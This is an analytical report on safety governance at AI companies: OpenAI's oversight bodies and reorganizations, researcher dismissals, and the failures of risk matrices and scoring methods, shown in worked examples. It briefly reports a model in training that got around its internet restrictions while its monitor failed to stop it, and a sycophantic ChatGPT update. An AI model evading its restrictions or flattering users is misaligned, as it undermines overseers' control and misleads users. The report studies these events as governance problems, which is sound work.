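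Kolter testified on May 12, 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" (trial transcript, quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, also reported that he told the court about formal delays.

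This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than read summaries. Kolter was under oath, although his answer also helped OpenAI defend itself against Musk's claim that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The requests for information may matter more than the two formal delays, because they allow the committee to hold up a launch while the evidence is incomplete, without first showing that the model is dangerous.

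In the quoted answers, Kolter doesn't identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. The committee could have made OpenAI wait a day for a missing table or retrain a model, and his description would fit either. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Leaders may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept.

The committee's approval right covers "safety and security", but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not explained how it interprets those words. It is therefore unclear which concerns can reach the committee, since that depends partly on how the company defines risk. A test result about biological weapons presumably counts. A chatbot that flatters people might count only as a product problem, and a decision not to call the police about a user might never go beyond the managers responsible for investigations.

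The committee may also lack the staff to look for problems itself. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any. Its members serve part-time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. All the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The advocacy groups behind these findings opposed much of the restructuring, and a lack of public evidence does not prove that the committee has no staff. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the Hugging Face investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the alarms in June and early July.

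Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI staff, is responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards. Not For Private Gain argues that the Frontier Governance Framework, which regulators can enforce, does not give the group this responsibility. The group still makes recommendations under that framework, but OpenAI might be able to reduce its role without breaking the promises for which California can fine the company.

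### The routes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the Anthropic policy in force in late 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the company's main safety official, decided together whether the risks and safeguards were acceptable. The decision then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company proceeded. Employees could report violations anonymously to the officer or the board. Being able to go to the board was useful because the officer helped design and carry out the policy, so a complaint about the policy could easily be a complaint about the officer.

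An official who shares the decision has more power than an adviser but may find it harder to criticize the result. OpenAI's advisory group can record that it recommended against a launch. A Responsible Scaling Officer who approves a launch and then has doubts has to question a decision that was partly their own.

Google DeepMind's approval process is harder to follow. Under its framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will approve the response when a model reaches a warning threshold. The framework lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", but doesn't specify which makes the final decision. Their responsibilities range from advanced AI to trust and compliance across Google, so they could reasonably weigh the same finding differently. This wording comes from an older version of the framework, and Google may have clearer internal instructions.

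### Owners, advisers and auditors

Banks and other large companies often organize this work into "three lines of defence". The people whose work creates a risk own it, which means they must keep it within agreed limits. Specialist advisers choose the methods for assessing it and challenge the owners' judgments. Internal auditors check whether both groups do their jobs, and report to the board without needing permission from the managers they audit.

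In an AI company, the research and product leaders would be responsible for the risk of a launch, and a body such as the Safety Advisory Group would advise them. An auditor might then check whether the group had seen every failed test before it gave its advice. The auditor would need to find out whether the experts had the right evidence and could speak freely, but would not need to know whether a model can design a virus.

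The European Union's code of practice follows nearly the same plan. It asks companies to assign responsibility for owning systemic risks, for supporting and monitoring their management, and for assurance, which an audit chief might provide. It also calls for a board committee or independent body to oversee the whole process. The Future of Life Institute's comparison allows a rough match with the three companies' frameworks in late 2025:

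| Role | EU code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide and own the risk | Clearly assigned owners | Company leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more governance councils |
| Advise and challenge | At least one member of management | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer | AGI Safety Council |
| Audit | An assurance role reporting to the board | Independent security audits for High models | Security audits, plus a roughly yearly outside review of procedures | Auditing mentioned only as an example of a safeguard |
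| Oversee | A committee or independent body | Safety and Security Committee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same councils |

All three companies have risk owners and some sort of adviser, though Anthropic's officer fills both roles. Audit is the weakest of the three functions. OpenAI's audits concern security controls, so an auditor might confirm that the company encrypts its model weights without checking whether leaders had rejected a safety recommendation. Anthropic's outside review of procedures comes closer to filling the audit role. The outside assessors OpenAI announced in November 2026 could do part of this work, but they study models and safeguards, whereas an internal auditor would also study the managers.

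Under the code, people responsible for risk should also have enough resources, access to information and protection from retaliation. These conditions matter at least as much as the titles, because an adviser who depends on the owner for promotion may hold back some objections.

### The July 2026 merger

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) reports this in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, citing Wired. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis.

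In the three-line model, this looks like a step backwards because it puts advisers under someone who also owns part of the risk. Glaese is responsible for both safety testing and research deadlines, so if a test threatens a deadline, she may settle the disagreement before the Safety Advisory Group hears about it.

But a separate safety team can easily get involved too late. The flattery in the April 2025 update came from training choices, which a team that reviewed only finished models could not have changed. Safety staff who work with researchers can object when a reward signal first looks dubious. A leader responsible for safety may also protect these employees' time better than a research head who sees them as outsiders.

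The merger would be easier to defend if safety staff could take an unresolved objection directly to the board committee. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers violations of the framework, but many serious disagreements are about judgment rather than violations. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over researchers' concerns, which is some evidence that the new structure did not silence safety staff.

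### The dispute over the Preparedness team

According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI made a second change at the end of July, disbanding the Preparedness team weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) adds that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

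OpenAI responded on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as a team. Both describe specialists in charge of separate subjects. OpenAI could call them a team because they share a boss and follow the same framework, while a reporter could say the team no longer existed because its members now work in different places.

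Preparedness had recently been a distinct team. In May, Kolter listed it in court alongside the safety systems, alignment and model policy teams and others that handled investigations. He said about 200 people worked on safety in total. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to lead preparedness. The August 18 statement named Jain but not Scandinaro, so it was unclear whether anyone still led preparedness full time.

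The three subjects the spokesperson named match the dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks. The spokesperson did not mention harmful manipulation or loss of control, two categories in the newer governance framework. Other staff may cover them, since OpenAI has an alignment team. But if OpenAI assigns its experts according to the older framework, it could have trouble deciding who is responsible for a risk that appears only in the newer one.

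### Specialist owners or a single team

A specialist who has worked in a laboratory can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, while a generalist may be impressed by any answer that sounds technical enough. A cybersecurity specialist can also work beside the engineers who build the filters for hacking requests. When one named person is responsible for a subject, everyone is less likely to assume that somebody else is handling it.

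The drawback is that each owner sees only part of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three owners each accept a 2% chance that a model will contribute to severe harm in their own area. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^3 \approx 0.059$$

or nearly 6%. All three could correctly say that they had stayed within their limit, while the company accepted almost three times as much risk as any of them had approved. Somebody has to add the numbers up, or at least notice that three nervous approvals are more worrying than one.

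A concern can also involve more than one subject, as the Hugging Face break-in involved both security and alignment. One team responsible for every severe risk would have a better chance of recognizing both aspects. But by both accounts, that team already existed when staff missed the significance of the alarms in June and early July, so having one team is evidently not enough if the information never reaches it.

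It probably makes most sense to have both specialists who produce the evidence and a small group that compares it on a common scale. The Safety Advisory Group could do the comparing, but its members would need time to read beyond the finished reports, and specialists would have to tell them about findings that fell just short of a threshold. OpenAI did not say in its reply to the *Financial Times* whether this happens.

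### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr. In October 2026 *The Atlantic* published his essay on why he had quit the company after three and a half years. He blamed its culture and did not think another rule would fix it.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach the company calls iterative deployment. He argued that this approach by its nature "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). It also puts an employee with a vague worry before a launch at a disadvantage. If everyone expects to repair problems afterwards, "we'll fix it later" is a reasonable answer to almost any objection that lacks proof.

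He wanted AI companies to copy the layers of backup that keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster at nuclear power stations and busy airports. He also wrote that he had never had a colleague at OpenAI who had experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system. If that is right, the company lacked people who had spent their careers in organizations with independent auditors and formal ways to stop work.

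One of his examples was a model in training that got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut the model down automatically. The system alerted employees quickly enough but did not shut the model down, so protection still depended on a person responding to the alert.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures address some of the failures Robinson described, but not his complaint about launch pressure.

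His account is good evidence of what it was like to prepare safety reports at that pace. It is weaker evidence that leaders ignored particular warnings, because news reports of the essay don't describe any warning he raised that leaders dismissed. Some readers online suspected that he had waited to speak until he was rich enough, and wanted former employees to disclose their shares. Money might explain when someone feels able to speak, but it isn't evidence of whether the reports were rushed.

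### The three dismissed researchers

By October 2, 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, then posted the letter publicly. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

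They describe three different situations. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. The letter says that he removed sensitive details from what he shared, that he consulted his managers, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.

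Wang, whose case did not involve outsiders, had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it. According to the letter, the company failed to do so, and she accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

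OpenAI said it fired all three researchers because an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the company's statement in Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

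The main factual disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. The researchers say they followed the norms of the time, and that staff were still writing policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent. OpenAI could settle part of this by publishing the rules and the dates it adopted them, without revealing what the three researchers had shared. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he too wanted more clarity, asking what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

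The three researchers can describe what tasks they had, whom they consulted and what managers told them, and someone could check much of this if the emails still exist. They have no direct knowledge of why executives decided to fire them, and they may not know what the investigation found. They also can't establish how frightened their former colleagues are, but their worry is plausible. An employee who doesn't know why the three were fired has a reason to avoid anything resembling what they did, even if OpenAI was right to fire them.

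The letter also suggests that open disagreement had been common, since 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow frontier development. That many people would probably not have signed if they had expected to be punished. The dismissals might have changed this, and signing a petition about the whole industry is also safer than telling an outside evaluator about a specific problem.

The three asked OpenAI to say exactly how employees may work with outside safety groups, as Anthropic had partly done in its agreement with METR. They also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but METR was among the outside assessors OpenAI announced the following month.

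## The four definitions compared, with a worked ranking

The people who approve a launch receive findings from teams that count different things. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, the four functions gave different answers to six basic questions about risk:

| Question | Product | Security | Trust and safety | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts? | Mainly users', as far as it shows in their behaviour | Mainly the company's and its customers' | Users' and that of people they threaten | The public's, if it is very large |
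| What does the team count? | Ratings and returning users | Flaws, intrusions and affected machines | Accounts and conversations (single replies at Meta) | Dangerous abilities, and deaths or dollars per incident |
| How does it measure them? | A/B tests and testers' impressions | Severity scores and network records | Automated flags, then human reviewers | Capability tests and expert assessments |
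| Where is the line? | No fixed line for the April 2025 ChatGPT update | No fixed line for stopping a test before the Hugging Face break-in | A broken rule for a ban, a credible and imminent risk for a police referral | High and Critical thresholds, or more than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| What happens if the evidence is unclear? | The product ships | The test continued in June 2026; now staff pause it after a severe alert | The company does not call the police | The company treats the threshold as crossed |
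| Who decides? | People OpenAI has not named | On-call staff, in June 2026 | Managers, though which ones is in dispute | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule |

Most of these answers come from OpenAI, so some of the differences may reflect one company's habits. None of the lines includes a numerical probability. The police test comes closest, because "credible" is a rough judgment of likelihood.

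### Ranking four invented findings

Suppose a company with 800 million weekly users learns four things about a new model shortly before launch. All the numbers are invented.

- Finding A is a mild harm that affects 0.1% of users, for example by making them slightly too dependent on the model.
- Finding B is a possible disaster. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone will use the model to kill 100,000 people.
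- Finding C is a security flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, which exposes 10,000 accounts.
- Finding D is a 2% fall in user satisfaction.

Assume that the mild harm affects the same 800,000 people all year, and that only the disaster kills anyone. The order then depends on the scale:

| Scale | Mild harm (A) | Disaster (B) | Security flaw (C) | Lower satisfaction (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
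| People affected in an average year | 1st: 800,000 | 3rd: 1 | 2nd: 10,000 | 4th: nobody harmed |
| Expected deaths a year | Joint 2nd: 0 | 1st: 1 | Joint 2nd: 0 | Joint 2nd: 0 |
| More than 50 deaths in one incident | Below the line | 1st: above the line | Below the line | Below the line |
| Severity score | No score | No score | 1st: 9.8 | No score |
| A/B result | Probably no visible change | No visible change | No visible change | 1st: 2% worse |

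Each finding comes first on at least one scale. Even the count of people affected depends on debatable choices. If a slightly dissatisfied user counts as affected, the fall in satisfaction could move from last place to first. The disaster moves up to second if staff count the 100,000 people it would kill without adjusting for how unlikely it is.

The A/B result favours small changes that affect many people. Suppose 10,000 people try each version, each gives one rating, and 80% normally give a thumbs-up. A 2% fall would reduce that share to 78.4%. The standard error of the difference between the groups, a measure of random variation, is about 0.57 percentage points, so a fall of 1.6 points would probably be distinguishable from chance. The mild harm would affect about ten people in the trial, and even if all ten switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the share would fall by only 0.1 points.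 If they enjoyed the behaviour that harmed them, as users enjoyed the flattering ChatGPT update, it might not fall at all.

### Making the disaster a hundred times likelier

If new tests lead staff to raise the disaster's probability to 1 in 1,000 a year, expected deaths rise from 1 to 100. The order stays the same on all five scales, so a manager who saw only the rankings would miss the change. The disaster already ranked first on expected deaths and was already over the mass-harm line. It remains third on people affected, with an average of 100 a year, and still has no severity score or visible effect on the A/B test.

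The new probability does matter if someone is willing to compare mild harms with deaths. Let $w$ be the fraction of a death that one mild harm is equivalent to, and $p$ the yearly probability of the disaster. The mild harm is worse overall when

$$800{,}000\,w > 100{,}000\,p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w > \frac{p}{8}$$

At the original probability, the mild harm is worse than the disaster if fewer than 800,000 cases of it are as bad as one death. At the higher probability, that threshold falls to 8,000. Someone who thinks 100,000 cases are as bad as one death would therefore rank the mild harm above the disaster before the new tests and below it afterwards.

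### Why no single scale settles the order

The right value of $w$ depends on how much people care about different kinds of harm, so testing the model can't determine it. A product manager and a biosecurity expert could reasonably disagree about it. Adding privacy and satisfaction would require two more exchange rates.

Some engineering methods combine different kinds of harm anyway. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, criticizes Failure Mode and Effects Analysis for putting annoyances, failures of a product's functions and failures of safety on one severity scale from 1 to 10. Analysts then multiply the severity rank by other ranks, including one for frequency. Suppose staff give the fall in satisfaction 2 for severity and 10 for frequency, and the disaster 10 for severity and 1 for frequency. If we ignore the method's other factor, the fall in satisfaction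 scores 20 and the disaster scores 10. The multiplication is meaningless because the ranks show only order, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2 but need not be five times as bad.

Better arithmetic would not remove the uncertainty about the disaster, because its probability is only a degree of belief. Suppose staff think 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million are equally plausible. Expected deaths come to

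$$\frac{100 + 1 + 0.01}{3} \approx 34$$

a year, or 34 times the middle estimate. Almost all of that comes from the most pessimistic figure. A frontier-safety team can therefore raise its estimate a great deal just by admitting that it is unsure, which is correct but will probably sound suspicious to a team with a launch date. Krisper favours replacing ranks with numerical ranges, and a range would at least let both teams see where the 34 came from.

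Many organizations instead use a risk matrix, a table that combines a frequency category with a severity category to give a rating such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. It also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Yet people widely assume that the ratings follow an underlying numerical order, according to Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009).

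Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which two fuel leaks are rated using a matrix from an American military standard. The first leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The second releases ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, but an ounce is classed as a negligible spill and ten pounds as at least a marginal one. The matrix therefore rates the first leak medium and the second high, even though the first loses more than five times as much fuel each week.

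On the same matrix, all four invented findings could get a medium rating. The mild harm and the fall in satisfaction are frequent but negligible. The disaster is catastrophic but improbable, and staff might call the security flaw marginal and occasional. If they call the disaster "remote" instead of "improbable", its rating rises to high. Calling it "occasional" would also give a high rating.

Matrices do worst when more severe events are less frequent, which is common because people work hard to prevent disasters. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 has a risk of 0.09 (the two multiplied together) and is rated medium because its severity is high. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 has a larger risk, 0.14, but is rated low because neither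 value is high. In this example, every hazard rated medium is a smaller risk than every hazard rated low, so a manager who used the ratings to choose between them would do worse than by choosing at random.

Matrices may rank real risks better than Cox's argument suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used Canadian data to examine 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, yet the matrix still put the medium risks above the low ones, although the low category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers reproduced Cox's problem only after adding generated data points that fitted the same pattern. They concluded that organizations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but should not decide by the ratings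 alone.

This seems right for AI companies too. A matrix can get four teams talking about the same findings, but it would be a mistake to treat a medium rating on every finding as a reason to launch.

People can also misread a matrix that has no such errors. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices were not always better than plain text. According to *The Risk Matrix*, the Winton Centre's leaflet about this research, people using one design got 7 of 18 comparisons right, and people using another got 11. Part of the difficulty was that each step on the likelihood scale meant a fivefold increase. Someone who sees likelihoods labelled 2 and 4 may think the second is twice as large as the first, when it is 25 times as large. Labels that showed the true ratio, such as 5 and 125, helped.

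### Many deaths without a single incident

The mass-harm line also depends on how deaths are grouped. OpenAI's governance framework gives more than 50 deaths "arising from a single incident" as an example of severe harm. Suppose a new model raises the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for 1.2 million people, about as many as show possible signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT each week. This hypothetical increase would cause 120 extra deaths a year, more than twice the framework's figure, but each would be a separate incident, so the total could grow for years without meeting the numerical test.

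By comparison, a model with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of helping someone kill 51 people at once would cause about 0.0005 expected deaths a year, less than a 200,000th as many. Its worst case still exceeds the figure, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would count such a small chance as "material".

OpenAI could still choose to treat the separate deaths as severe harm, because its Preparedness Framework doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. But at 120 deaths a year, it would take nearly 17 years to reach 2,000, the lowest reading of the framework's "thousands".

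There are good reasons for a single-incident rule. One attack that kills 100,000 people could overwhelm hospitals and governments in a way that the same number of deaths spread over decades would not. Investigators can also usually tell that an attack happened, but they might struggle to detect 120 extra deaths among more than a million people already at risk. Without a rule like this, a frontier-safety team could become responsible for almost everything that goes wrong with a popular product.

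The rule works less well when one decision causes many separate deaths. If a faulty update gave thousands of people the same dangerous medical advice and 60 of them died in different cities, it is unclear whether that would be one incident or 60, because the framework does not define an incident. Counting by cause would make it one, which would make sense for a launch decision because the company could prevent all 60 deaths by withholding the update.

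### What each team does when it is unsure

Teams can reach opposite decisions from the same degree of doubt. Suppose staff think there is a 5% chance that a serious worry is justified. A frontier-safety team would ask for stronger safeguards because it cannot rule the worry out. A reviewer considering a police referral would probably not call a 5% chance "credible", and a product team would ship if no blocking check had failed.

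The burden of proof therefore differs. By OpenAI's account, testers who had doubts about the April 2025 ChatGPT update had to justify delaying it. In the police case, O'Leary (2026) described a search for evidence of danger, whereas OpenAI tightened security around Astra because it lacked evidence that Astra was safe.

These differences partly reflect how much harm a mistake would do. The formula for police referrals applies to any precaution, which is justified when the probability of harm exceeds $C/(B+C)$, where $B$ is the harm it would prevent and $C$ is the harm done by taking it needlessly. For a frontier model, $B$ can be so large that even a small probability justifies action. A needless referral harms someone who has done nothing dangerous. O’Leary cited users' privacy, and OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that officers arriving unannounced could cause a young person "distress",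 according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson, who represents families suing the company, quotes this point to criticize it, but the harm is real.

The product default is the hardest to defend on these grounds, because holding an update for a week or two usually does little harm. If a bad update does 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, the company should wait whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The best objection to waiting is that vague doubts are common. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so holding each for two weeks would have meant ten weeks of delay in total. A product team could reasonably launch despite a general feeling that something is off, but wait when several testers describe the same problem.

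The frontier default is also less strict than it sounds. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated uncertain thresholds as crossed, which is weaker than promising to do so every time. A model that crosses a threshold can also still be released, as Astra was after OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A company can therefore be very cautious in judging whether a model is dangerous but much less cautious in judging whether its safeguards are good enough.

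These defaults can change. OpenAI's later rules for launches, police referrals and security alerts all made it easier to act on incomplete evidence.

### Where the cases differ, and where separate definitions help

In most of the cases, someone noticed a problem before the company dealt with it. But the warnings failed for different reasons, so no single remedy would have worked for all of them.

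A sycophancy test might have supported the testers who disliked the ChatGPT update. Meta's leaders already knew about the objections to its romantic companions, so its safety staff needed more authority. Reviewers in the police case needed a lower threshold, and the staff who traced an alarm to OpenAI's hacking test needed a rule requiring them to stop. Astra is the exception, because OpenAI restricted the model before anyone had reported harm from it.

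Separate definitions are useful when teams make different decisions. A security engineer may have only minutes to decide whether to disconnect a machine, and a severity score is quick to use. A reviewer has to judge one person, and the average for 800 million users is almost no help with that. A product team choosing between two versions needs to know which one people prefer. A frontier-safety team has to consider events that have never happened, so it cannot wait for user data.

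Most findings also don't need a place in a common ranking. If engineers can fix the hypothetical security flaw in an afternoon, they should fix it without first comparing it to a possible disaster. The comparison matters when two problems need the same staff, or when fixing one makes another worse. For example, a filter that reduces the chance of the disaster might lower satisfaction by 2%. The product team's A/B test would show the drop in satisfaction but not the reduced chance of disaster.

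All four teams could let the mild harm through. It might break no content rule and involve no intrusion, and it falls far short of 50 deaths and barely changes the results of an A/B test. Trust-and-safety staff could estimate that it affects 800,000 people, but unless the company has decided how many is too many, the estimate isn't a clear reason to delay the launch.

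## What interviews and organizational research say about the mismatch

Several interview studies found that people who build and test AI systems often think of risk as whatever could make their own part of the product fail. The studies also found that people who notice a problem often lack the power to delay a launch, so agreeing on a definition of risk would not settle every dispute. Sociologists have described both difficulties for decades, mostly in organizations that fly spacecraft or run nuclear reactors.

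### How testers and developers describe risk

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or closely related work. The group included in-house and outsourced testers, engineers who tested alongside their main job, university researchers and one product manager. Some of the work resembled content moderation. More than half the participants had been red teaming for less than a year.

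Interviewees disagreed about what red teaming was. A tester at an outsourcing firm described imitating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems, much as a security team would. An in-house tester said he was there "to test the systems and users" and watched how both reacted. An outside expert in risk management compared the job to content moderation. A product manager who worked on AI for schools avoided the word "harmful" and called misleading material "not good".

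With so few people in each role, the effect of the job is hard to separate from that of the employer. An outsourced tester looks for what the client is paying to find, whatever he personally considers a risk.

Some employers narrowed the definition further. At a social media company, four people each monitored part of a keyword list and discussed only the words on it. The risk expert wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones. When asked whom they were protecting, participants gave vague answers, such as teenagers or "only consumers" of a shopping platform.

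Eleven participants said testing began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release, when a serious finding was expensive to act on. The outsourced tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of one exercise that the testers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. An engineer at a shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm on AI safety because it expected regulators to go after the worst. Both participants seem to have understood the risks well enough, but their companies had reasons to avoid hearing about them.

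In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents on different product teams. Each developer first rated how relevant various risks were to their product. The researchers then picked five of the relevant risks at random and asked the developer to rank them and explain the order. Finally, the developer drew a diagram of one risk, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other and the team's safeguards in between.

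The developers were engineers, but they reasoned much like a product team and mostly ranked risks by their effect on the product. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent do its task badly, 13 prioritized effects on whether people would use it, 12 failures after deployment, and 11 legal or regulatory trouble. One put off addressing the risk that his agent would exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map".

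The errors developers would accept also depended on what the agent did. A developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards would not tolerate invented answers, because they could cost users heavily and break regulations. Another, whose agent repaired computer systems, set a minimum success rate of 80%, because he thought the agent would do more harm than good below that.

The developers also set limits on what they were responsible for. Fifteen said they had little control over risks in parts that other teams had built, or risks they considered someone else's job. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and regarded regulation as the organization's concern. Twenty-two said safeguards added engineering work, even when they accepted responsibility.

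Lee and colleagues contrast these priorities with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, in which jobs and privacy were among the public's main worries about AI. The contrast is fair for jobs but less clear for privacy, because 14 developers worried about agents leaking company secrets or personal data. They saw privacy as a matter of preventing leaks, as a security team probably would. The counts also show only who raised a subject in an hour-long conversation. The researchers chose developers who had already worked on risks, so other developers may pay less attention to risks.

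### How "AI safety" became a list of faults

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers who build software with models trained by others think about "AI safety". The researchers analysed 16 interviews, surveyed 86 practitioners and classified 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents.

Most interviewees took "AI safety" to mean faults in their own software. One talked about offensive or illegal answers, another about privacy and unsupported claims. A third listed jailbreaks, stolen data, racist output, hallucination and bugs in code copied from a model. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced "AI safety" with "AI failures" in their analysis.

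However, the interviewers helped produce this result by steering the conversation back to technical faults when someone brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence. The study is good evidence that developers readily treat "safety" as a set of engineering problems, but it cannot show that they never think about broader risks.

The comparison with real incidents is more revealing:

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey (out of 5) | Share of reported incidents |
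|---|---|---|---|
| Bad material in data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| The model leaking private data | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable models | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The two concerns that developers rated most important in this table caused the fewest reported incidents. Developers rated careless use lowest, although it featured in almost a third of the incidents. They may have done so because they can inspect their own data but have much less control over what others do with the finished product.

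The gap is probably smaller than it looks. All the ratings are high and differ only slightly. The public also sees a chatbot's bad answer more easily than a flaw in its training data, so the database will miss many data problems. Still, a company that asked only its developers to list the risks would probably hear too little about users.

### Earlier studies of ethics staff

Researchers found similar problems before ChatGPT existed. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) combined fieldwork with interviews of 17 people, most of whom were responsible for ethics at large technology companies. These "ethics owners" struggled to find out how their companies defined ethics or where it belonged. Ethics overlapped with legal review, safety, content moderation, policy, research and product design.

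In practice, ethics work often came to mean avoiding losses. One participant remarked that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money". This gives executives a reason to listen, but mostly about harms that could also hurt the company. *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) identified another difficulty: technology companies are good at solutions that work at scale, while ethical harms depend on particular circumstances. Meta's rules for rating single chatbot replies, for example, were easy to apply millions of times but could not take account of who was reading.

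Interviews for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, 2020) suggested that the organization around these employees affects their work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites that research as evidence that companies' structures and incentives hinder responsible AI work.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) described those incentives in more detail. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Product teams were usually friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money. One interviewee said people weren't hostile to her suggestions but were under pressure to "get this thing out".

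Ethics staff also had trouble quantifying fairness and harm. When one recommended software for testing fairness, engineers asked whether the passing score was 80% or 85%, and there was no clear answer. An intern had to look for proof that a company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw evidence that strong. The company's default was to keep increasing engagement, so uncertain evidence counted against the person raising the concern.

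Some staff responded by changing their vocabulary. One woman rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product". This can work when a harm also makes the product worse. It would have been less useful against the flattering ChatGPT update, which users liked.

Ali and colleagues concluded that when a company has no set procedure for stopping a launch, whoever objects bears the risk personally. One man left his job because he expected to have to become a whistleblower and saw nothing to protect him. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups, who were also often the most committed to the work.

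Later research confirms much of this. The Chinese testers also arrived late and annoyed people who had deadlines, and the IBM developers also found it easier to justify work that helped the product. Ren and colleagues found that junior staff and women did much of the unpleasant testing. But the IBM study did not examine retaliation, and none of the three newer studies tested the finding that frequent reorganizations disrupt ethics work.

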